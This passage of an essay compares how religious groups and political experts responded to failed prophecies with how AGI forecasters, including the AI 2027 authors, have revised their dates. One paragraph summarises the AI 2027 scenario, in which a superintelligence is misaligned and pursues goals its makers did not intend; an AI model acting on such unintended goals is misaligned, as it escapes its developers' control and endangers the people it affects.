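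Melton thinks that most of Miller's followers kept some form of the faith. The modern Adventist churches show that the movement had successors, but we can't tell from them how many of the original believers were still believers in, say, 1850, because a small group can grow into a large church by recruiting new members.

Dawson (1999), in *When prophecy fails and faith persists*, reviewed how groups cope with failure and why they react differently. He warned against relying too heavily on Martin's group and thought Festinger had overemphasized recruiting. But he concluded, in a passage that Kelly quotes, that Festinger was right to expect that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy". That could be true even if most groups did not survive.

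Other scholars think Festinger framed the question wrongly. *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails* (Dein, 2001) studies the Lubavitchers, a Hasidic Jewish movement with strong messianic hopes, and criticizes Festinger for neglecting the believers' own perspective. *How Prophecy Succeeds* (Chryssides, 2010) goes further and argues that it is outsiders who see prophecy as a prediction that can fail. In Chryssides's view, Jehovah's Witnesses use prophecy mainly to discern a divine plan in history, and they changed their dates more because they had revised their biblical chronology than because predictions had failed.

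The Witnesses' history partly supports Chryssides. The Society traces the 1975 date to a review of its chronology carried out between 1935 and 1944. The review found, among other problems, that a poor translation of two verses in Acts had thrown off earlier calculations by more than a century. It began ten years after the disappointment of 1925, so it doesn't look like a hurried excuse. But a family that sold its house in 1974 was surely treating 1975 as a prediction, and the Witnesses also recognized failure. The Society's own history describes some of its calculations as mistaken and says that they caused "serious disappointments".

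### The groups nobody studied

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly argues that the most common outcome after a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that scholars have missed this because they mostly study the groups that survived.

Kelly also rechecked the examples behind the two reviews. According to his summary, of the five groups Melton offers as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson listed the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, although it was already defunct according to his own source.

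Survivorship bias could distort the evidence even if every case study were accurate. A group that survives has members to interview, a newsletter and perhaps an official history, while one that breaks up within a month may leave only a newspaper story. Suppose that 100 groups predict the end of the world, 20 survive the failure, and scholars notice 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the others. Scholars would then know of 18 survivors and 8 groups that broke up, and the survival rate would appear to be about 69% instead of 20%.

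| | All groups | Groups that scholars notice |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 20 | 18 |
| Dissolved | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 26 |
| Share that survived | 20% | 69% |

A careful review of the 26 published cases would conclude that most groups survive, when in fact four out of five dissolve. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds of survival among studied groups = true odds × (chance of noticing a survivor / chance of noticing a dissolved group)

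In this example, the true odds of survival are 1 to 4, and scholars are nine times as likely to notice a group that survived as one that didn't, so the odds among studied groups are 9 to 4. If scholars were only twice as likely to notice a survivor, the apparent survival rate would be 33% instead of 69%. The real ratio is very hard to estimate because it depends on groups nobody noticed. Some bias may also run the other way, since a spectacular collapse may attract more reporters than a quiet reinterpretation.

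Kelly finds that even in the published case studies, movements most often dissolve after a failed prophecy. If those studies overrepresent movements that survived, the true survival rate must be even lower, so Kelly does not need an exact figure for the bias.

Whether a movement survived depends on what counts as the same group. After Russell's death, his successor made so many changes, and so many members left, that many scholars consider the Witnesses an offshoot of the movement Russell started. On that view, the Witnesses' later growth is weak evidence that Russell's own movement survived. Similarly, one could say either that the Millerite movement split up in 1844 or that it became several churches.

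It is also hard to show that a failed prophecy destroyed a group, because small new religious groups often break up without one. A fair test would compare groups whose date had passed with similar groups of the same age that had never set a date. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, report that people who left Jensen's group after 1980 usually gave quarrels or doctrinal disputes as their reasons, though they think the failure may have contributed to the disillusionment. Quarrels were much more common after the date, so the two causes are hard to separate.

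Kelly also finds that groups do better after a failure if their prophecy came from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if it came from personal revelation or from a leader who claimed to be divine or psychic. This makes sense because when Miller's date passed, his followers could decide he had misread the Bible without losing faith in it, while Martin's followers could check what the aliens had said only by asking Martin. Jensen's group had both kinds of authority. He claimed to be the return of Jesus, but his followers in Missoula could also turn to more than a century of Baha'i teaching. Over the summer of 1980, they talked less about Jensen's predictions and more about living by Baha'i principles.

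### Surviving without doubling down

Even if Melton and Dawson were right that groups tend to survive failed prophecies, that would not show that believers become more committed. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, conflated the two ideas in 2011, after the radio preacher Harold Camping's predicted Judgment Day had passed. It described the work of Melton, Dawson and Dein and concluded that true believers tend to "redouble their faith". Melton wrote that times of testing usually strengthen religious groups. But he also proposed that scholars discard the theory that believers recruit harder after a prophecy fails, at least until someone found a case that confirmed it.

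Recruiting is only one possible sign of doubling down. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) objects that scholars have reduced Festinger's theory to the question of whether recruiting increases. A believer's certainty also matters, but it is much harder to measure, and most evidence about it comes from what believers later told researchers.

Jensen's group shows that a movement's survival can be misleading. It still existed in 1995, after its leaders had set twenty dates in fifteen years for Armageddon or for disasters leading up to it. After the first failure, Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would strike the earth in 1986. His assistant Neal Chase then made eighteen predictions in the 1990s, mostly about a nuclear bomb in New York. Much as Festinger would have expected, the two men responded to each failure by sending out more press releases, seeking interviews and telling members to recruit.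 In October 1994 Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record!" The two men had many explanations for the failures, including that the event had happened spiritually, that something else had fulfilled the prophecy, and that God had granted a reprieve.

The ordinary members had mostly stopped paying attention to the predictions. A former officer of the group told Balch and colleagues, "I think we're immune to it now." Members had dismantled their shelters by 1986. They also began to prepare excuses before a predicted date instead of after it, such as that God might be testing them again or that Jensen was "only a man". The morning after the comet failed to strike, they went to work as usual. In 1996, Balch and colleagues found only one member who still attached much importance to the predictions, and he said he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000.

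Not everyone in the group was doubling down, though its press releases gave that impression. In time, even the leaders grew more cautious. They predicted smaller disasters, asked less of their followers and began to hedge in advance. Before one of the predicted dates for the bombing of New York, Chase said, "I don't really care if the bombing is today, tomorrow, or next year".

### What carries over to belief in AGI

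A missed date does the most damage to people who have organised their lives around it. Balch and colleagues suggest that the more central a prediction is to someone's identity as a believer, the more they will need to convince others when it fails. People who expect AGI soon have no common date, and most have other reasons to carry on with what they are doing. An engineer at an AI company still has a salary, colleagues and a product to work on if AGI does not arrive in the predicted year. The company's survival after a missed forecast would therefore be almost no evidence of how its staff deal with a failed prediction. The religious cases are a better guide to the behaviour of people who have stopped saving for retirement or given up a career because they expected AGI by a particular year.

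Kelly's finding about authority suggests that belief in near-term AGI could outlast many missed dates, because much of that belief rests on test results and computing trends that anyone can look up. After a miss, believers can blame the forecaster and still trust the trend, much as the Millerites blamed their arithmetic and still trusted the Bible. They could do this whether or not AGI was close, so the persistence of the belief is poor evidence either way. But a trend, unlike the text of Revelation, can change. If progress on the tests stalled for years and believers remained just as confident, the comparison with the Millerites would be much stronger. Some people instead trust company insiders who say they know what is coming, which is closer to relying on personal revelation, at least until outsiders can try the systems themselves.

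A forecaster's probabilities, like the excuses that Jensen's followers prepared, make a missed date easier to accept, and critics may also object that they are only a more sophisticated version of those excuses. But "he's only a man" is compatible with any outcome, whereas a forecaster who gave a milestone an 80% chance will get a bad score if it doesn't happen.

A study of whether AI forecasters become more committed after a missed forecast will have to look beyond today's best-known believers. Relying on executives' public statements would repeat the mistake of judging Jensen's group by its press releases.

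## Experiments and tracked predictions outside AI

Much of the evidence about failed prophecies comes from what believers later said they had believed. These accounts are unreliable, as Balch and colleagues found when some of Jensen's followers denied ever having been convinced. Researchers who want to know how far a disappointment changes someone's mind have to measure the belief beforehand, or randomly assign people to different experiences and compare them. They have done so with students, followers of a radio preacher, and professional experts on world politics.

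### A dollar for a lie

The most famous experiment on cognitive dissonance appeared three years after *When Prophecy Fails*. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male Stanford students do two deliberately dull tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

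The experimenter then told some of the students that his usual assistant could not come in. He offered students in one group a dollar each, and those in another twenty dollars each, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. This "participant" was a woman the researchers had hired. A control group told no lie. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

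One might expect a larger payment to change more minds, but Festinger predicted the opposite. In his theory, a person's discomfort depends on

D / (D + C)

where D is the combined weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person did, and C is the combined weight of the thoughts that justify it. Twenty dollars is a good reason to tell a small lie, so C is large and the discomfort is slight. A dollar is a poor reason, and a student who accepted it can feel better by deciding that the tasks were quite enjoyable after all.

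The results fitted the theory. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students who received twenty dollars and +1.35 among those who received one. Psychologists often express such differences as an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. Calculated from the published statistics, the gap between the two paid groups was about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. But each group had only 20 students, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from just above zero to about 1.3 standard deviations.

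Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded the data of 11 students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Five had guessed the purpose of the payment, three had refused the job or the money, two had told the woman the truth, and one had asked for her phone number to explain everything later. The students who refused to tell the lie were probably the least likely to come to believe it. Excluding them is a small-scale case of survivorship bias that affected the one-dollar group more.

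### The replication

Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay in favour of something they opposed, and reminded only some of them that they were free to refuse. According to the theory, students who agreed freely should feel more pressure to change their minds than those who had no choice, because they can't blame the experimenter for the essay. Two reviews of such experiments had put the average effect at 0.81 and 0.51.

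Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction in the largest dissonance experiment so far, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the experiment on a 1983 study that found an effect size of 2.40 with only ten people in each group. They registered their methods and main analyses before collecting data, and recruited enough people to detect an effect size of 0.20.

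At nearly every laboratory, the essay was about a rise in tuition fees. A third of the students had to argue in favour of it. Another third also argued in favour, but were first reminded that taking part was voluntary. The rest heard the same reminder and wrote about other policies the university should consider. All the students then rated the unpopular policy from 1 to 9, and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

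| Group | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier rating | Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The prediction about choice failed. Students who were free to refuse did not end up more favourable to the policy than students who had to write, with an effect of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The reminder did make students feel much freer to decline.

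Writing the arguments still had an effect. Students who argued for the unpopular policy rated it about half a point more favorably than students who wrote about something else (an effect size of 0.26), but they remained firmly against it.

Vaidis and colleagues note that this smaller effect could support Festinger's original idea, which was about inconsistency rather than choice. Students who argued against their own opinion did report more discomfort and conflict. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up supporting the policy least, the opposite of what we would expect if people changed their minds to relieve the conflict. The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. The experiment can't rule this out, and it wasn't designed to show what part feelings played.

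The replication has other limits. Many of the students took part during the COVID-19 pandemic, with masks and extra distance, though results did not differ significantly between laboratories. It also varied choice rather than payment, so it did not repeat the comparison between one dollar and twenty. But the older result has many of the faults that made the later ones doubtful. In *When replication fails*, a reply to a commentary on the replication, Sleegers (2024) reports that small samples and a lack of open data are widespread in dissonance research. The Harmon-Joneses point out that thousands of experiments have tested the theory, but these problems make that number less reassuring.

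Another commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, draws on studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing and on the new archival work on *When Prophecy Fails*. People in those settings made real sacrifices, which a laboratory task of typing about tuition fees for five minutes cannot reproduce.

Neither laboratory experiment involved a failed prediction, so neither shows what people do after one fails. The result most relevant to forecasters is the small shift among students who wrote the essay, which suggests that arguing for a position in public may move people slightly towards it, whether or not they volunteered. Someone who has spent years writing that AGI is near, or that it is far away, has argued for their position far more than those students did.

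### The backfire effect

For several years, many people believed that political psychologists had found something close to doubling down in ordinary newspaper readers. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had students read mock news stories, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to believe that it did. The result was called the backfire effect.

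Other researchers have rarely been able to reproduce the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and chose many of the issues because they divided the parties. None of the corrections backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts even when those facts were awkward for their own side.

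Nyhan accepted this in a 2021 review, *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*. He concluded that corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement often fades or is undone by what politicians and the media tell them. A false belief can therefore last for years even if contrary evidence never makes anyone believe it more strongly.

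These experiments are a better guide to how audiences respond to correction than to how forecasters do, because the participants read corrections of other people's claims and lost nothing by changing their minds.

### Money for after Judgment Day

Harold Camping's followers had much more to lose. Camping, the president of a Christian network called Family Radio, taught that God would judge the world on 21 May 2011. The saved would rise to heaven, and everyone else would suffer until 21 October, when God would destroy the earth. CDAMM's *May 21st Movement* estimates that he had perhaps three to five thousand dedicated followers. One of them, a New York transit driver, left his job to hand out tracts in Southeast Asia.

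In *The Economics of Faith*, the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tried to measure how sincerely Camping's followers believed the world was about to end. On 8 and 15 May, outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, they offered followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, which would be worthless if the world ended on 21 May. For comparison, they made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, who also expect Christ to return soon but set no date.

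Each person received a sheet with fifty amounts between $1 and $500, and circled those they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. Coin tosses then decided whether the choice would count. If it did, a researcher drew one of the amounts at random. A person who had circled that amount received a cheque for it, dated four weeks later, and anyone else received $5 at once. Nobody could gain by misstating their preferences, because the answers determined only which payment people received, not its size.

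| | Camping's followers | Seventh-day Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
| Median sum needed to wait four weeks | $500, the top of the scale | $7 |
| Average sum needed to wait four weeks | $487 | About $20 |

Only one of Camping's followers would wait for less than $500, and nearly all the others turned down even that. The Adventists answered much as people do in ordinary experiments on patience, so confusion or distrust of the researchers probably doesn't explain the difference.

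The choices also imply a probability. A typical Adventist considered $7 in four weeks as good as $5 now. If one of Camping's followers was equally patient but refused $500, then he or she must have thought that the chance of the money being of any use was below

7 / 500 = 1.4%

and so must have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Nearly all of them had also said that they were certain. Augenblick and colleagues conclude that the belief was sincere, and that people weren't just saying what their friends wanted to hear.

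The amounts at stake were smaller than they look because each participant's choice had only a chance of counting, 50% for half of the participants and 6% for the other half. Someone who refused all the later payments gave up about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. This difference had no visible effect on the choices, but with only 23 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The ethics board did not allow larger sums. About half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part, some because they considered the offer gambling or work on the Sabbath.

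The 98.6% figure may also reflect how firmly followers had committed themselves, as well as how likely they thought the event was. To a follower who thought that God saves only those who fully believe, circling $500 would itself have been a dangerous sign of doubt. The choice was hidden from other followers, but the follower would have expected God to see it. In Augenblick and colleagues' own model, people choose to believe partly because belief earns salvation.

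This design separates real confidence from talk well, and some people have applied the same principle to AGI by betting on it. But the study measured belief only before the date. Augenblick and colleagues had asked the followers how they expected to adjust their beliefs if 21 May passed uneventfully, but because they had promised anonymity, they couldn't find the same people afterwards to compare their answers with what they then believed.

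### What Camping and his followers said afterwards

Instead, the researchers studied a message board where believers discussed the prophecy. They collected all 1,538 posts from the month before and the month after 21 May. An assistant coded each post for features such as the dates it mentioned and its emotional tone.

In the last days before 21 May, most posts were messages of faith and hope or goodbyes. The board then fell quiet for a few hours. Camping had said that the judgment would begin where the sun first set that day, near New Zealand. Two hours after that sunset, the board's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Users endorsed this in eight other posts. When midnight passed in Jerusalem, someone pointed out that the calculation left out daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. Users then proposed new dates, usually no more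 than a day away, until Camping spoke on 23 May.

This is a clear example of postponement, since the believers changed as little as they could and each change gave them only a few more hours. But the board attracted the people most eager to find an explanation. Those who gave up the belief that weekend had little reason to post, and nobody knows how many did. Augenblick and colleagues also describe most of the posts in words rather than counting them by type. They report that a large share of members admitted they could have been wrong about the date or about whether the judgment would be visible, but still believed in the judgment itself.

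*Rationalizing Judgment Day* (Sarno and Aponte, 2015) coded the explanations Camping gave on his radio programme in the three weeks after the predicted date. He reaffirmed the original prediction 42% of the time by pointing to parts of his timetable that nobody could check. Nearly a quarter of the time, he attributed the outcome to God, usually to God's mercy or sovereignty.

Camping's main claim was that 21 May had been an invisible, spiritual Judgment Day, and that the world would still end on 21 October. By CDAMM's account, he taught that no one else could be saved and that the network's only remaining task was to "Feed the Sheep", so his followers had no reason to recruit anyone. Festinger had expected people in this position to seek converts, but the movement, which had just sent caravans across North America, turned inward. Camping had a stroke on 9 June, and after 21 October his followers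 scattered into rival groups.

Camping himself came closer to doubling down, though over a much longer period. In his 1992 book *1994?*, he proposed September 1994 for the return of Christ but did not claim to be sure. After that prediction failed, he suggested a few other dates, then gave none for almost a decade. By 2011 he was saying that there was no longer "any question". His confidence had grown since the failure, but he attributed this to new discoveries in the Bible, and the seventeen-year gap makes it hard to attribute the change to a single disappointment.

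### Experts who said in advance what would change their minds

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' predictions in the 1980s, after watching political advisers explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), a summary of one of his talks, liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side had expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but both could explain them afterwards without revising their beliefs.

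Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most of the questions had answers within one to five years, and the experts gave probabilities, so he could score the forecasts. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Some of the experts were badly overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. That is a costly error under the Brier score. Someone who says 90% about such events scores, on average,

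0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

which is exactly what a person who knows nothing gets by saying 50% every time. An honest 70% would have scored 0.21.

*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that scores some of the project's forecasts over more than twenty years, says that critics who wanted to expose false expertise exaggerated how poorly the experts had done.

Tetlock measured how experts responded to their mistakes, and this part of his project is the most useful for comparison with failed prophecies. He first asked experts how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an event was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was correct. Under Bayes' rule, those answers determine how much confidence an expert should lose if the event does not happen. He later asked the experts again how confident they were, and compared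 the actual change with the prescribed change.

Suppose that an expert is 80% sure that hardliners control a certain government. If they do, she thinks there is a 90% chance that they will block a reform this year. If moderates are in control, she puts the chance at 30%. The reform then goes through. By her own figures, this had a 10% chance of happening under her view and a 70% chance under the rival one, so her confidence should fall to

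(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 36%

The advantage of this method is that it does not depend on anyone else's opinion of the evidence. The expert said in advance what the outcome would mean, and Tetlock judged her only by that statement.

Most experts changed their minds too little. How much they changed depended on their style of thinking. Tetlock, borrowing from Isaiah Berlin, called experts who know one big thing hedgehogs and those who know many small things foxes. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their views by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the opposite direction.

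In the invented example, a typical fox would drop from 80% to 54%, and a typical hedgehog to 72%. The table shows what would happen if the expert kept making the same forecast about similar reforms, with the same probabilities, and was wrong every time.

| Confidence in the original view | At first | After one miss | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the full prescribed distance | 80% | 36% | 8% | 1% | Below 1% |
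| Moves 59% of it, like a fox | 80% | 54% | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| Moves 19% of it, like a hedgehog | 80% | 72% | 63% | 55% | 47% |

After four misses, the hedgehog is still more confident than she should have been after one, and she would need six to fall below that level. Yet her confidence has fallen after every miss. Someone who checked only whether she still held her old view after three misses would wrongly conclude that no evidence could change her mind.

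Part of the trouble started before the events. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, notes that experts almost always set their odds as if their own view were correct. In the example, the expert should give the blocked reform a probability of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

because she accepts a 20% chance that moderates are in control. Most of Tetlock's experts would have left out the second term and said 90%.

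Many of Tetlock's forecasters also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Foxes did this less than hedgehogs. Collins reports Tetlock's remark that it is hard to tell people they were wrong if they think they were right. Balch and colleagues had noticed the same misremembering in Montana, but Tetlock had the original numbers on file.

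### "Almost right" and other defences

Tetlock also recorded how experts justified keeping their views. Besides the "off-on-timing" and "close-call" defences, his book includes an appeal to bad luck, according to CXO Advisory, an investment-research site. In his 2007 talk he added a defence he had heard from experts on the Iraq War, "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances". He also describes experts who blamed an outside shock or said the conditions for their prediction had never been met.

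Any of these defences can be true. Whether one is fair depends largely on what the forecaster had said before the event.

| Defence | What the forecaster says | What would make it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Off on timing | It will still happen, only later | The original forecast gave some probability to later dates |
| Close call | It almost happened | Evidence from someone without a stake in the forecast shows how close it came |
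| Bad luck | The less likely outcome occurred | The forecaster's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time |
| Outside shock | Something unrelated got in the way | Nobody could reasonably have allowed for such a shock in the forecast |
| Conditions not met | The prediction applied only if something else happened first | The condition was part of the original forecast |
| The right mistake | It was safer to err in this direction | The forecaster had said beforehand which error would be worse |

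The last defence differs from the others because it excuses a decision rather than a probability. A government may be right to prepare for a flood that has only a 10% chance of happening, but the fact that sandbags are cheap does not justify an official's claim that the chance was 90%.

The excuse that a prediction almost came true is especially easy to abuse. Tetlock found in related experiments that people readily accept that history almost went differently when this saves their theory, but reject the same kind of argument when it threatens the theory. The tendency was strongest in people who dislike ambiguity. A simple check is whether a forecaster who claims to have been "almost right" about failed predictions also sometimes admits to having been almost wrong about successful ones.

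These defences help explain why the experts changed their beliefs too little. An expert who says a reform went through only because the hardline leader fell ill is treating the reform as weak evidence, although she had earlier agreed that it would be strong evidence. She may have learned something new about the illness that justifies a smaller change. Tetlock's prescribed changes can't allow for everything an expert learns between the two interviews, so some of the shortfall may be legitimate. But new information should sometimes make a failure count more heavily against an expert's theory and so justify a larger change than the prescribed one. If experts were only taking account of what they had learned, they would have overshot the prescribed changes about as often as they fell short.

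### Which study comes closest to AGI forecasting

A typical AGI forecaster is a secular expert with a reputation to protect and published probabilities. The table compares the people in the main studies on these traits.

| | Stated a probability beforehand | Researchers measured belief again after the event | What the person had to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the replication | No, only an opinion | Yes, though the event was writing an essay | Almost nothing |
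| Camping's followers | Yes, near certainty | No, only posts by unidentified believers | Jobs, savings, family ties and hope of salvation |
| Tetlock's experts | Yes | Yes | Professional pride and a favourite theory |

Tetlock's experts are the best match for people who forecast AGI. Both groups considered questions on which informed people disagreed, and many of Tetlock's experts had built careers on one way of seeing the world. Camping's followers resemble only the few people who are almost certain of a date for AGI and have arranged their lives around it.

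If AGI forecasters behave like Tetlock's experts, a year that goes against their predictions will usually lower their confidence, but by less than it should, given their own earlier statements. Those who reason from one big idea, such as a believer's view that computing power drives progress or a sceptic's view that language models cannot really reason, would probably change their minds least. Tetlock's results give no reason to expect either side to be more honest with itself than the other.

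A forecaster who revises too little, say by moving only a fifth of the way after each surprise, has to keep revising in the same direction, as the economic forecasters in Nordhaus's study did. In AGI forecasts, this pattern is easier to see in the probability given for a fixed date than in the median date, which tends to move later even when forecasters revise enough.

Tetlock's experts are only partly comparable to AGI forecasters. He promised them anonymity, so they could admit a mistake to him privately. A well-known AGI forecaster has to do so in front of critics, supporters and perhaps an employer, which could make the forecaster more stubborn. In the religious cases, the leaders who had made the predictions in public defended them longer than most of their followers did. But publishing a forecast also makes some of the defences harder to use, because anyone can look up the old number.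 Many AI forecasters have also practised giving probabilities, some in tournaments that included questions about AI, and this may make them more like foxes than the commentators of the 1980s were.

Forecasters can also become more fervent after a miss. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs raised their probabilities when the evidence should have lowered them, though Collins does not report how many. To show that an AGI forecaster has done the same, a critic would need to find that the forecaster raised a stated probability after news they had earlier agreed would count against the prediction.

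## How the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*, has left an unusually full record of its changing AGI forecasts. Its members have published new median forecasts several times since April 2025, usually with their reasons. In November 2026, after moving their dates both later and earlier, they returned to 2027 for one important milestone.

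### What the title year meant

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. By about the start of 2027, AI does all of the company's coding. It then speeds up research so much that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at virtually every intellectual task, exists by the end of that year. This superintelligence is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. The story has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down.

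AI 2027's five authors did not all expect AGI in 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, traces the median forecasts of two of them. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had a median of 2028 for AGI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. Both used a demanding definition of AGI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

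Two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but Lifland chose 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out.

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely. In November 2025, seven months after publishing the scenario, they added a note explaining this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they tried to write down what they thought most likely, then had to add details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the particular goals of their fictional AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

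AI 2027 was written one period at a time, with each period following from the last. A story written this way tends to run early, because an author can make an honest best guess at every step and still end up with a story that is faster than he or she expects events to be. Suppose a story has three steps, each with a 50% chance of taking four months, a 30% chance of taking eight and a 20% chance of taking sixteen. A writer who picks the most likely length for every step will finish the story in twelve months, but the chance of all three steps going that fast is only 12.5%. The most likely total is sixteen months, and the median is twenty-four.

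### The published dates

The table shows how the two authors' median dates have changed. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
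|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 | 2031 | The group's first model and the arguments behind it |
| July–August 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down; Kokotajlo: a discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
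| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| April 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new forecasting methods |
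| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | In 2027 | In 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

### The later dates of 2025

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved back by about two and a half years. A forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year would have moved the median by only the nine months that had passed, so most of the shift was a change of mind. Kokotajlo acknowledged it in November 2025, writing that things "seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

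The group also replaced its model that winter. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. The group had to reverse this judgement within a year.

The press reported the new dates in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories. The AI Futures Project complained that several of these stories implied the authors had been confident of 2027. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's settings for the model.

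The most important error was comparing the old mode with a new median. Measured from the old mode of 2027 to the new median of December 2030, Kokotajlo's AGI forecast seems to have slipped by about three and a half years, but his median moved by about a year less than that. The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and the model's website had displayed Lifland's settings by default. But the newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had made his forecast later by years.

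### Grading the scenario

Because their scenario contained so many figures, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could measure how far events were behind it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculates a pace for each quantity, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace in February 2026 was about 0.65.

A pace can be turned into a new date by stretching the scenario's calendar from the month of publication:

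new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

In the scenario, the jump from full coding automation to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 0.65 times that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly than before.

The average covers large differences between the quantities.

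| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

AI 2027 was badly wrong about SWE-bench. It predicted that the best score would rise thirteen points in a few months, from 72%, but the score rose only two and a half. Most of its qualitative predictions did well, including one that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

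In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated the grades and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It judged the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", accurate and the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. The group had seen no sign of the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together and making computing power a high priority, as happens in the scenario. It also doubted that the leading companies had reached the predicted level of security. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI.

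### The earlier dates of 2026

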